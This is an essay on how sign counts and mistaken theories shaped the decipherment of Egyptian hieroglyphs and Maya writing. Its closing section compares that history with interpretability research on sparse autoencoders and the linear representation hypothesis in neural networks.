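The explorer Carsten Niebuhr, who visited Egypt in the 1760s, drew up the first systematic but incomplete list of hieroglyphs. Earlier scholars had confused the inscriptions with the pictures beside them, and Niebuhr separated the two, which was necessary for counting the signs reliably.

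In 1797 Zoëga found too few hieroglyphs for each to stand for one word. He reasoned that each sign must have several meanings, or that signs must change their meaning in combination. He also suggested that some signs were phonetic. Any of these ideas would explain how scribes managed with so few signs, so he could not choose among them from his count alone. Young later noticed the same shortage and suggested that scribes wrote a word with two or three hieroglyphs, which was a good estimate.

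In the best-known count, Champollion compared the 1,419 surviving hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone with 486 words of Greek. The Greek figure must cover only the passage that matches those hieroglyphs, because the whole Greek text is about three times as long. The usual figure for different signs among the 1,419 is 166. Some popular accounts give 66, probably because someone dropped a digit.

The 1,419 hieroglyphs correspond to 486 Greek words, or almost three hieroglyphs per word. If each hieroglyph had expressed a complete idea, the Egyptian text should have had about 486 signs, and a loose translation could hardly account for three times as many. The ratio is even harder to reconcile with Kircher's method. He got a long sentence out of seven signs, so by his method the priests would have needed far fewer hieroglyphs than Greek words.

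Each of the 166 different signs occurs between eight and nine times on average. Even a repetitive decree of 486 words normally contains more than 166 different words, so the scribes must have reused the same signs in different words. There are also too many signs for a simple alphabet.

Either result could hold without the other. If Egyptian scribes had drawn a different picture for each word and added two decorative strokes after it, there would be three signs per word but hundreds of different signs. If they had instead used a small stock of signs, given each one many meanings and left the reader to choose, they could have written only one sign per word.

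Neither result shows that any hieroglyph stands for a sound. Road signs reuse a small set of shapes, such as a red ring around different pictures, and each shape contributes meaning. A symbolist could say that the Egyptians combined ideas in the same way, three to a word. Champollion could also reconcile 166 signs with something like an alphabet by allowing several signs for each sound.

An article from Watchtower, the Jehovah's Witnesses' publisher, dates the count to 1821 and presents it as the moment when Champollion saw that hieroglyphs could not be only symbols. If the date is right, the count did not fully convince him, because he was still calling the script essentially ideographic in September 1822. Quack (2025), in *Champollions Entzifferung. Ist 1822 das Epochenjahr?* ("Champollion's Decipherment: Is 1822 the Epochal Year?"), argues that the Rosetta Stone did more to inspire earlier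 attempts, which were at most partly successful, than to produce Champollion's final results. The count probably helped him doubt the old theory, but he needed the names and the comparison of parallel texts to replace it. By the time he published the *Précis* in 1824, he had looked at many more inscriptions and counted 864 different signs, as Polis notes.

### Thompson's shortage of signs

Thompson (1962), in *A Catalog of Maya Hieroglyphs*, numbered the affixes, the small signs that scribes attached to larger ones, from 1 to 370. He numbered the main signs from 501 to 856 and the heads, which he called portraits, from 1000 to 1087. These ranges contain 814 numbers, and the gaps between them left room for later discoveries. The catalogue covers both the books and the monuments, so no single scribe would have known all the signs in it. Estimates of how many were in use at any one time range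 from 200 or 300 to about 500.

All these totals are too large for an alphabet and too small for a script with a sign for every word. Knorozov found roughly 300 signs in the three Maya books he worked from, and argued from this total that the Maya script was of the same mixed type as Egyptian. He could infer the type of script from the count, but not how to read any of the signs.

Thompson had noticed a shortage of Maya signs twelve years before his catalogue. In *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* he described how freely scribes substituted one sign for another. He knew at least ten glyphs for the 360-day year and thirteen for the day, and thought that scribes had perhaps doubled the number of glyphs by giving signs a second form, as a head. Each new case of interchangeable signs, he wrote, "reduces the number of elements remaining to represent untranslated words". He concluded that, unless the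 glyphs were a poor means of expressing Maya thought, "most glyphic elements must have an extensive range of usages".

This reasoning is good, and Zoëga would have recognised it. But Thompson took a sign's different uses to be mainly different meanings. His example was the jade sign, which he gave at least five meanings.

Thompson could have concluded from the same shortage of signs that the script spelled its words. Scribes could arrange signs for the 80 or so Maya syllables in 6,400 different pairs and 512,000 different groups of three, so they could write a large vocabulary with few signs. We should also expect the exchanges of signs that worried him if several signs can stand for the same syllable. He treated the interchangeable signs as a loss to the script's vocabulary, but a script that spells its words doesn't need a separate sign for each one.

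Something like what Thompson proposed did happen in Egypt. The Egyptologist Collombert's *Combien y avait-il de hiéroglyphes ?* ("How Many Hieroglyphs Were There?") describes a sign for a monkey, an animal sacred to Thoth, the god of scribes. In temple texts of the Greek and Roman period, this sign could write "say", "scribe", "understand", "count" and almost twenty other things, all through its association with the god. If late Egyptian temple texts were the only writing we knew, Thompson's view of Maya would look quite natural.

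Counting signs could not show whether Maya signs had many meanings or spelled sounds. Thompson was so good at finding associations that he seldom found a use of a sign he could not link to its other uses. A sound value was easier to prove wrong. Knorozov's *tz*, for example, had to work in the words for both "turkey" and "dog".

### What counts as one sign

Before counting signs, a scholar has to decide which differences between them matter. Polis writes that no task is harder than telling characters from their variants in a script one cannot read, and that hieroglyphic birds all look alike to an untrained eye.

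Even Egyptologists have misjudged the number of signs. Many textbooks state that the script grew from about 700 signs in early times to more than 7,000 under the Greeks and Romans. Collombert traced both numbers to their probable origins. The 700 probably comes from the list in Gardiner's grammar, which has 769 entries by Collombert's count (others give 743), or about 650 without insignificant variants. Gardiner had collected only the most frequently used signs and said he could easily have made the list much longer.

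The figure of 7,000 comes from a catalogue of the type that the French archaeological institute in Cairo used to print hieroglyphs. The catalogue has about 15 signs on each of its 490 pages, or some 7,350 in all. But it lists variants of the same sign separately, because a printer needs them all. The first page alone has several versions of one seated man, including one with an open hand, one with a hanging arm, and mirror images of these. Some of the signs in the catalogue also come from much older monuments.

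Collombert instead counts two signs as different only if they differ in meaning or sound. A seated king with a white crown, which marks the king of Upper Egypt, is a different sign from one with a red crown, which marks the king of Lower Egypt. A king holding a whip and a king holding a sceptre are normally the same sign. By this rule he estimates 1,500 to 2,000 signs for the earlier periods and 2,000 to 2,500 for Greek and Roman times. This increase is modest compared with the tenfold one in the old textbooks, and some of it reflects the larger number of late texts that survive.

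A decipherer doesn't yet know which differences between signs matter, for example that the colour of a crown does and the object in a king's hand does not. Someone who treats every small difference as a new sign will get a total in the thousands and may conclude that the script has a sign for each word. Someone who lumps similar bird signs together may get a total small enough for a syllabary. It is safer to make a high count and a low one, and to trust only conclusions that hold for both.

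### Signs missing from the text

Short texts also leave out some of a script's signs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) compares this to estimating how many species live in a place from the animals caught so far. A list of the observed kinds can look complete, so people easily assume that a kind they have not seen does not exist.

In 1964 the British crystallographer Alan Mackay worked on this problem for the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete that nobody can read. Its maker pressed the signs into the clay with stamps. The formula that later writers credit to Mackay uses only the length of the text, *L*, and the number of different signs in it, *M*, to estimate the full inventory, *N*:

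N = LM / (L − M)

If a 300-letter passage of English contains 24 different letters, the formula gives 300 × 24 / 276, or 26. The Phaistos Disc has 242 signs by the usual count, 45 of them different, so the formula gives about 55. Mackay (1964) likewise estimated, in *On the Type-Fount of the Phaistos Disc*, that the maker had about ten stamps that do not appear on the disc. An inventory of 55 would suit a syllabary, but, as Polis remarks, the disc is too short for anyone to test a reading of it.

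Mackay's formula assumes a particular pattern in how often scribes use each sign. It implies that the chance of a given sign being missing from the text is N / (N + L), which is correct if sign frequencies follow an exponential distribution, with a few common signs and many fairly rare ones. If every sign were equally common, the chance would be about e^(−L/N), the approximation given in *The Statistical Compass*. When the length of the text equals the size of the inventory (L = N), Mackay's formula implies that half of the inventory is missing from the text, while the equal-frequency formula gives 37 percent.

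For the Rosetta Stone, Mackay's formula gives 1,419 × 166 / 1,253, or about 188 signs. This is less than a third of Gardiner's list and about a tenth of Collombert's estimate for all signs. A scholar who relied on this estimate would correctly rule out an alphabet but might well take the script for a large syllabary. By the same formula, a text of that length in a script with 650 signs should contain about 446 different ones, but the Rosetta Stone count is only 166.

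There are several reasons for the gap:

- **Common signs.** Egyptian scribes used a few signs constantly, such as the ripple for *n*. Rare signs are much rarer than the formula assumes.
- **One subject.** The text is a single decree full of repeated phrases, and the name Ptolemy alone takes up about 48 of the 1,419 signs. Collombert reckons that any sizeable body of Egyptian texts uses about 600 common signs plus 200 to 500 that depend mainly on its subject and length. He found more than 1,000 in the Pyramid Texts, a large collection of royal funerary spells, and over 400 others elsewhere in the same period. The decree is too short to use even the common ones.
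- **An open inventory.** The maker of the Phaistos Disc had a fixed set of stamps, but Egyptian scribes could make a sign out of almost anything they could draw. When horses and chariots arrived in Egypt, they added signs for them. No formula can estimate a fixed total if there isn't one.

Mackay's formula ignores how many signs occur only once, which also helps to estimate the size of a script. The statistician I. J. Good showed that the share of a sample made up of things seen once is a rough estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. *How many symbols are in a script?* (2017), a blog post, applies this idea to coded writings left by Henry Debosnys, a murderer hanged in New York State in 1883. They have 1,188 signs, of which 277 occur only once, so by Good's rule the next sign would have had about a 23 percent chance of being new. The post estimates that the full script had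 about 1,500 different signs. The surviving hieroglyphic text on the Rosetta Stone is longer than Debosnys's writings but has fewer than 277 different signs.

Researchers have also studied unread scripts by counting how often each sign occurs and where. The Indus texts use a few signs very often and many rarely, and fewer different signs are common at the ends of texts than at the beginnings. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) reports the same patterns in SIGIL, a comparison system whose workings are known. In SIGIL, 39 signs make up 80 percent of text openings and 10 make up 80 percent of endings, compared with 82 and 23 in the Indus texts. Sign frequencies also fall from common to rare at almost the same rate, measured as 2.57 for SIGIL and 2.59 for the Indus texts. A random process in which each use of a sign makes its reuse more likely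 produces this pattern of frequencies as easily as the use of words does.

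## Why the mistaken theories lasted and how much delay they caused

Zoëga and Thompson both noticed a shortage of signs, but this did not force either of them to conclude that scribes mostly spelled words by sound. European scholars treated hieroglyphs as symbols for four hundred years after Buondelmonti bought his copy of Horapollo. From about 1900 until the 1973 meeting at Palenque, leading Mayanists doubted that the glyphs recorded speech.

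The best-known explanation is that one man was to blame in each case, Thompson for Maya and Kircher for Egyptian. Michael Coe, an American archaeologist and early supporter of Knorozov, wrote the standard history of the Maya decipherment, *Breaking the Maya Code* (1992). Times Higher Education's *The writing system that survived fire and confusion* (2000), a review of a later edition, quotes the book's charge that Thompson was guilty of "single-handedly blocking the progress of decipherment for 40 years". Another review, *Breaking The Maya Code*, quotes Coe as saying that Kircher paved the way for Champollion's work on Egyptian hieroglyphs but also "impeded their decipherment for almost two centuries".

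Both charges overstate how much one scholar could do. The theories also lasted because they had some merit, not only because their supporters were stubborn.

### What decoding the calendar proved

Most Mayanists concentrated on numbers and dates, according to UNC Libraries. By 1915 scholars knew perhaps two-fifths of the glyphs. Nearly everything they could read concerned time, so it was natural to assume that the rest did too.

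Scholars would have decoded the Maya dates first whatever the monuments were about. Landa had supplied the signs for the days and months, and scholars could check a reading of a date immediately by arithmetic. Numerals are among the few true ideograms in everyday use. English and French readers pronounce 7 differently but understand the same number, although both languages are written with alphabets. Scholars therefore could not learn from the numbers how the other signs worked.

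Suppose a scholar thinks it equally likely that the monuments record only time and the gods or that they record the lives of kings. To take account of a new finding, the scholar multiplies the odds by the ratio of the finding's probability under one theory to its probability under the other. If specialists have a 95 percent chance of decoding the dates under either theory, the ratio is one, so their success leaves the odds even. If the scholar had favoured the first theory by three to one, those odds would not change either.

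Other facts about the inscriptions did bear on the question. The percentages below are illustrative.

| What scholars found | Chance if the monuments recorded only time and gods | Chance if they recorded the lives of kings | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could decode the numbers and dates | 95 percent | 95 percent | none |
| Dates took up much of the text | 90 percent | 60 percent | 3 to 2 for time |
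| Most other glyphs stayed unread after decades of work on the calendar | 20 percent | 80 percent | 4 to 1 for kings |

Together these turn even odds into 8 to 3 in favour of kings, which leaves the theory about time with a 27 percent chance. Thompson could have disputed the last row, because he expected the religious meanings of the glyphs to be hard to recover, so unread glyphs did not surprise him. To bring the odds back to even, his theory would have had to make the unread glyphs two-thirds as likely as the rival theory did. That is arguable, but the unread glyphs would then only have cancelled the small advantage he got from the number of dates, and decoding the calendar still would not have counted in his favour.

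The same mistake was possible with Egyptian, on a smaller scale. A Greek author who had heard from Egyptians what some hieroglyphs meant would get a few right whether the signs worked by symbolism or by sound, so Horapollo's thirteen good entries were poor evidence for symbolism. Scholars could not test de Sacy's rule about foreign names on Ptolemy and Cleopatra, because both names were foreign.

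### Loose readings and failed rivals

Kircher could read a theological meaning into any cartouche, so no inscription could show that he was wrong. Thompson made readings of this kind too, but he also did calendar work that could easily have been proved wrong and was not. Colleagues who had checked his dates therefore had some reason to trust what he said about gods and animals.

His reading of the fish glyph as "count" benefited from this. David Stuart, who refuted it, discussed its reputation in an interview for Night Fire Films' *Breaking the Maya Code* (2005), a documentary with the same title as Coe's book. He recalled that until the 1980s and even a little later, people hesitated to think that Thompson could be wrong about it. Stuart published his refutation in 1990, fifteen years after Thompson's death. The dates worked out, which gave Thompson's reading an air of proof. (Night Fire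 Films warns that its interviews are informal recollections that need corroboration. This one at least fits the dates of publication.)

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished research programmes whose new assumptions lead to successful predictions from those in which researchers add assumptions only to protect a theory. Thompson's work included both kinds. His 819-day cycle fitted a tablet that archaeologists found after he had written about it, but his theory that the monuments did not record human events needed a new assumption for many of the 110 dates that marked no round period. A colleague who judged his work as a whole would have seen a successful scholar with a few unsolved problems.

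The poor record of rival decipherers also protected him. Stuart thinks that Cyrus Thomas, who announced his "key" in 1892, had an interesting approach but did not know what counted as a single sign. The German scholar Eduard Seler, then the leading authority on ancient Mexico and Central America, made a devastating attack on Thomas. Stuart thinks many of the criticisms were correct, though Seler did not necessarily understand the script any better. According to RFE/RL's *Yuri Knorozov*, Knorozov later admitted to drawing heavily on Thomas's work. Useful work had therefore been neglected in a discredited publication for about sixty years.

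Maya specialists were right to reject the readings of Thomas and, later, Whorf, but they treated each failure as evidence against phonetic reading in general. Scholars of Egyptian had no such record of failures to cite, because hardly anyone had tried to read hieroglyphs by sound.

### Sages and peaceful astronomers

European scholars expected Egyptian priests to write about divine wisdom, and Kircher rejected the one available translation of an obelisk's inscription because it praised a king. Thompson's generation had similarly firm ideas about the Maya. *Symbolic victory*, a review in *Times Higher Education*, describes Thompson as almost fanatical in his belief that the Maya were peace-loving astronomers and priests. It compares him with Sir Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, who revered the Minoans of Crete and wanted to keep them apart from the Greeks, whom he considered vulgar.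 Thompson likewise set the Maya apart from the Aztecs, whom he associated with human sacrifice.

Peter Mathews, who helped reconstruct the list of Palenque's kings, told Night Fire Films that the older consensus treated the glyphs as sacred writing in which mentioning individuals would have been sacrilegious. Nobody had yet been able to recognise a name, but this belief made the lack of personal names in the known readings look like a discovery about Maya religion.

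The expectation also affected what scholars recorded. Ian Graham, a British explorer who spent decades photographing Maya monuments, told Night Fire Films that Morley lost hope of deciphering anything beyond the dates. Morley decided the rest would be boring, mostly battles between gods in outer space, and generally photographed only the opening part of an inscription.

Graham's worst example is from Calakmul, a remote city in southern Mexico. Carnegie Institution workers there used beams to lever up monuments that had fallen face down. Someone photographed them raising one stone just as the inscription on its side came out of the ground, but only glimpses of the text are visible between the workers' legs. Around 1950 looters sawed the inscriptions off the sides, and no proper photograph of them exists.

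Lost texts of this kind would have been especially useful for comparing spellings or looking for kings. Because Morley expected to find nothing of interest in them, later scholars had less evidence to show that he was wrong.

### How much authority Thompson had

Thompson held influential posts for most of his career. He was a curator at the Chicago natural history museum from 1926, then worked for the Carnegie Institution until he retired in 1958. *Sir Eric Thompson, 1898-1975* also records that he was president of the International Congress of Americanists in 1952, the year of Knorozov's first paper. He received medals in 1945, 1955 and 1962 and a knighthood in 1975. He never held a university professorship, so his influence came mainly through his books and reviews.

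Thompson's books were hard to avoid. The obituary calls *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* unsurpassed 25 years after it appeared. Mathews grew up in Australia, where the only work on the glyphs he came across was Thompson's catalogue. Thompson also answered opponents quickly and kept repeating his objections to Knorozov until 1971. Stuart says that because of Thompson's position, counter-proposals met with "immediate dismissal".

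It is harder to show that anyone's career suffered. The *Times Higher Education* review claims that most Mayanists could not contradict Thompson if they wanted to advance, but it gives no example. The known dissenters did reasonably well. *American Antiquity* printed Knorozov's article a year before it printed Thompson's reply. David Kelley published his defence of phonetic readings in Mexico in 1962, after Alberto Ruz accepted it, and later taught at Calgary. Proskouriakoff contradicted Thompson on the central question of what the monuments were about, and he conceded the next day.

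Some people may still have kept quiet. Kelley told Night Fire Films that Floyd Lounsbury, the Yale linguist, could read Russian and had been following Knorozov's work since before Kelley knew of it. But according to Mathews, Lounsbury had published very little on the Maya by 1973. He may have been cautious or busy with other things. Blom's American colleagues who were afraid to write to Knorozov were afraid of being investigated by the authorities, not of Thompson.

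Kelley found Thompson one of the more difficult people he had known, extremely sure of himself but capable of changing his mind. Thompson was willing to argue with the young Kelley, though he did not necessarily pay much attention to him. In 1926 Thompson and a friend had themselves founded the "Young Men's Maya Association" to debunk their elders. The next year he disproved the conclusions of his expedition leader, Thomas Joyce, at a site in Belize. Joyce published Thompson's report anyway and noted his own disagreement, but Thompson did not give Knorozov a similar hearing.

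Other accounts of Thompson are kinder. Elizabeth Benson, who organised the meetings at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington where much of the work on Palenque continued, told Night Fire Films that his contributions were "tremendous". She thought he was getting older when the new ideas arrived and was not ready to accept Knorozov's. Benson had met him but never seriously talked to him, so she was judging mainly by his work. Barthel, in *Sir J. Eric S. Thompson (1898-1975)*, described him as the most versatile leader of international Maya research. But Barthel was writing an obituary of a friend, and praising Thompson's versatility does not rebut Coe's charge.

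Coe also took a side in the dispute he described. He backed Knorozov and Proskouriakoff in the first edition of his textbook *The Maya* in 1966, as Stephen Houston recalls in *Appreciating Mike*. According to Times Higher Education's *Tour guide for foreign fields*, the "experts" panned the book for backing Knorozov. Coe's wife translated Knorozov into English, and Coe attended the Palenque meeting. Champollion's accounts of his predecessors had shaped the history of Egyptology in the same way, since each man described a dispute that his own side had won.

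This does not make Coe wrong, and his evidence of Thompson's hostility to Knorozov is solid. But the reception of Coe's textbook also counts against the idea that Thompson controlled the field. From 1966, general readers and new students could buy a book by a Yale archaeologist that supported Knorozov. That same year, Coe, Lounsbury and Proskouriakoff helped plan a new project to publish every Maya inscription, according to the Peabody Museum's *About the Maya Corpus*. By then, people who disagreed with Thompson were helping to decide what the field would do next.

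### What else was missing

A mistaken theory delayed a decipherment only if scholars would have succeeded sooner without it, which depends on whether they had the other things they needed. Of Zender's five conditions for decipherment, a theory can supply only the type of script. Zender notes that all but a very few decipherments have depended on a text in two languages or two scripts.

For most of the period, scholars studying Egyptian writing lacked both the language and a translation. Hardly any European could learn Coptic before Kircher's books of 1636 and 1643, and nobody had a usable translation before the Rosetta Stone was found in 1799. Domitian's obelisk in Rome had Greek words spelled by sound, but no translation to show which names to look for.

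Maya scholars were better off, because Landa's list had been in print since 1864. But few of them knew a Mayan language. Blom wanted to live in Yucatán and learn Yucatec but never found the time, and Thompson admitted that he was no linguist. In this case the theory was partly responsible, since a scholar who thought the glyphs expressed ideas had less reason to learn Mayan grammar.

Stuart doubts that the work would have gone much faster even if Thompson had accepted phonetic signs. He says scholars in the 1950s and 1960s did not have all the inscriptions to compare. The new project to publish them did not appoint its first director, Graham, until 1968. Later readings also depended heavily on new material, as Stuart knew from his own reading *ts'i*, which relied on painted pots.

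The early readings needed much less. Knorozov used printed copies of three books. Kelley found the name Kakupacal in Hermann Beyer's 1930s study of the inscriptions of Chichen Itza. Beyer, a German scholar at Tulane, could read little except the dates and thought the glyphs stood for ideas. He had compared the texts using rubbings that Morley had lent him.

Beyer's collection contained eleven examples of one sequence of five signs. Knorozov's values for four of the signs gave *k'a-k'u-?-ka-la*, which matched the name of a ruler in colonial Maya records, so the missing sign should have been *pa*. It looked like Knorozov's *pa* with cross-hatching added, and Kelley concluded that the cross-hatching made no difference. Knorozov was not convinced, but according to Kelley, many people who had resisted the earlier evidence were. The material for this test had been in print for over a decade when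 Knorozov published his first paper.

The same is true of some of the work that followed the Palenque meeting. In 1974 Benson watched the group at Dumbarton Oaks work out a new glyph using a copy of Alfred Maudslay's drawings and photographs. Maudslay, an English explorer, had begun recording Maya monuments in about 1880. The shortage of published texts therefore better explains why many signs stayed unread into the 1980s than why so few people accepted the principle before 1973.

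The Cold War slowed the decipherment of Maya writing, but less than it might seem. Politics cut Knorozov off from most of his foreign contacts and kept him away from the ruins, but his argument still reached scholars in the West. Thompson had read it by 1953. Kelley met Knorozov in Copenhagen in 1956, where they spoke in Spanish, their only common language, and he later explained the argument to a group at Harvard that included Coe and Proskouriakoff. The two men wrote to each other after the meeting until Knorozov decided that he had better stop.

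Funding also mattered. The Carnegie Institution abolished Thompson's division in 1958, just as the debate over Knorozov was getting under way in English, and the field lost its largest employer. Kelley blamed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the institution, and thought he had preferred atomic science to archaeology.

### How many years

The estimates below give the number of years the theory might have delayed each decipherment, after allowing for the other things scholars lacked.

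| Period | What scholars lacked apart from the right theory | Delay the theory could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, 1419 to 1636 | Coptic and a usable translation | very little |
| Egyptian, 1636 to 1799 | a usable translation | probably little |
| Egyptian, 1799 to 1822 | a second known name with several letters in common with Ptolemy's | 3 to 20 years |
| Maya, 1864 to about 1910 | reliable identifications of the animals in the books | unclear, and mostly due to the alphabetic theory |
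| Maya, about 1910 to 1952 | people who knew Mayan languages | 15 to 40 years |
| Maya, 1952 to 1973 | published inscriptions and contact with Knorozov | up to about 10 years |

For Egyptian, the low estimate of the delay is three years, from 1819, when Young published correct values for several signs but then made little use of them, to Champollion's breakthrough in 1822. The high estimate is twenty years, starting in 1802, when Åkerblad had half of a demotic alphabet and knew Coptic. The true figure is probably closer to the low estimate, because until Champollion had Cleopatra's cartouche, he had no good second name to compare with Ptolemy's. Young tried Berenice, but it shares few letters with Ptolemy.

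Coe's "almost two centuries" therefore cannot be right as a measure of the harm Kircher did. For nearly 150 of those years the Rosetta Stone had not yet been found, and Kircher's books on Coptic shortened Champollion's work.

The early Maya decipherers lost time mostly because they took Landa's list for an alphabet, rather than because they thought the glyphs stood for ideas. By 1910 Landa's page and the three Maya books were in print, and Allen and Tozzer had just identified the animals pictured in the books. A scholar with a good Yucatec dictionary might have read "turkey" and then "dog" at almost any time after that. By 1936 Blom was certainly using a dictionary to explain Landa's signs. The delay until Knorozov's 1952 paper was therefore 42 years counted from 1910, or 16 counted from 1936.

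A serious objection to these figures is that the right theory was evidently not enough to decipher Maya writing. Brinton had roughly the right theory in 1879 and Blom had it in 1928, but neither of them read a Maya text with it. De Rosny had the theory in 1876 and had also read the word for "turkey", but he got no further. Decipherment also needed someone patient enough to check each sign's sound value against other words. But the wrong theory kept the number of people who might have done this very small, and Whorf, the best-qualified linguist among them, worked carelessly. The lower figure is therefore safer.

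After 1952, the work at Palenque also depended on Proskouriakoff's method, published in 1960, and on Berlin's studies of the city's inscriptions, the last of which appeared in 1968. If specialists had taken Knorozov seriously from the start, they might have reconstructed a list of kings in the early or mid-1960s, perhaps ten years before they did.

Coe's figure of forty years is possible, towards the high end, for the delay caused by the theory as a whole, but it is too long for the delay caused by Thompson alone. Even if Thompson had stayed in Argentina, where he worked as a gaucho after the First World War, Morley, Beyer and Long would still have doubted that the glyphs wrote sounds, and there would still have been few linguists to contradict them. His opposition mattered most after 1952, when there was a good argument to oppose. It probably accounts for a large part of the ten years lost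 then, along with the Cold War, the closure at the Carnegie Institution and the mistakes in Knorozov's translations.

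## Whether theories of neural network representations could be wrong in the same way

Decipherers of Egyptian and Maya writing had to assume something about what a sign was before they could read anything. Similarly, researchers who study artificial neural networks can see every number inside a network but have to guess which parts represent something. Since about 2022, most of them have worked from the theory that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in a space of numbers, and that it stores more properties than it has neurons. To separate the properties, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against parts of this theory, and some researchers have gone back to the simpler idea it replaced.

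### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them until the network does its task well. For a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Because the weights come from training, engineers can fail to understand why a network produces a particular answer even though they can follow its arithmetic exactly. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

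Single neurons were the natural place to start. Researchers collected the passages or pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what they had in common. This worked for some neurons and failed for many. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) found a neuron in their small language model that was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They called such neurons polysemantic and concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

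They looked instead for units spread across many neurons, which they called features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". The activations of a layer at any moment form a list of numbers, *x*, with one number per neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction *d* in the space of such lists, and the activations are roughly the sum of the features present:

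x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *f* gives the strength of one feature, and most are zero at any given moment.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of an elephant and a pink ball. Adding the two pictures gives a blur, but the sum of the network's activations for them closely resembles its activations for a single picture that contains both objects. Subtracting the activations for "ball" from those for "pink ball" and adding those for "elephant" gives something close to the activations for "pink elephant".

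Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero.

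- If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0.
- If the first two are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features show up, at half strength.
- If all three are present, the directions cancel out and nothing is left.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is realistic for features like a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also makes single neurons look incoherent. In this example, the first neuron's activation goes up with the first feature and down with the other two, whether or not the three are related.

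### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If superposition is real, researchers know the activations but not the directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse one has to do this with few features at a time. For each list of activations *x*, it computes the strength of every feature and then rebuilds the list from them:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

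Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and the directions *d* to make this quantity as small as possible over a very large number of examples:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features, so it pushes most features to zero. Researchers keep each direction at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every *f* smaller and every *d* longer. They also choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty, and *n*, the number of features. Anthropic's main autoencoder in 2023 had 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

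The autoencoder produces directions without names. Researchers usually label them with a method that OpenAI developed for neurons, which *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* extends to combinations of neurons:

1. They run a lot of text through the network and collect the passages where a feature is strongest.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share.
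3. A language model that has only the description predicts how strong the feature will be on each token of other passages.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

The early results were impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a human rater gave the median neuron in Anthropic's small model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability and the median feature 12. In 2024 the company found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a much larger model, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 paper described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Knorozov was similarly confident in 1952, when he declared the decipherment of Maya writing finished.

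### Evidence against the theory

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some features in trained models clearly depended on what the model had learned, but the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones. This may be because text already consists of sparse features, such as particular words, and a random network largely preserves them. A feature that is active on the word "Tuesday" will get a clear label and a good score in either kind of network. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned.

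The features also change with the size of the dictionary, the set of features an autoencoder learns. In Anthropic's 2023 work, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues later trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first one, and it broke these down further. A feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers concluded that the method does not find a single correct set of units.

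If autoencoder features were the units a network works with, they should also be useful for detecting properties of its input. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, especially in kinds of text absent from the training examples, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

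This comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because they might find something that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe finds only what a researcher already has labelled examples of. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of enthusiasm for autoencoders an overcorrection.

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. An autoencoder could give each day its own correctly labeled feature and still miss that the days form a cycle. Chris Olah of Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, thought that the field could adapt to such features with little change. But he said that if representations did not add and scale linearly, it would be "back to the drawing board".

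Even if every feature has one direction, the features may not add up to the activations. Suppose a network represents an elephant as a combination of "large", "grey" and "animal", and later layers also use "elephant" as a single feature. The network uses all four features, but adding them all would count the elephant twice, so an autoencoder has to use either the first three or "elephant".

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used steering vectors to test whether representations add and scale. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a direction stands for a feature, adding more of it should strengthen that feature. Hewitt found a single direction that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing in a negative tone. He also found pairs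 of vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

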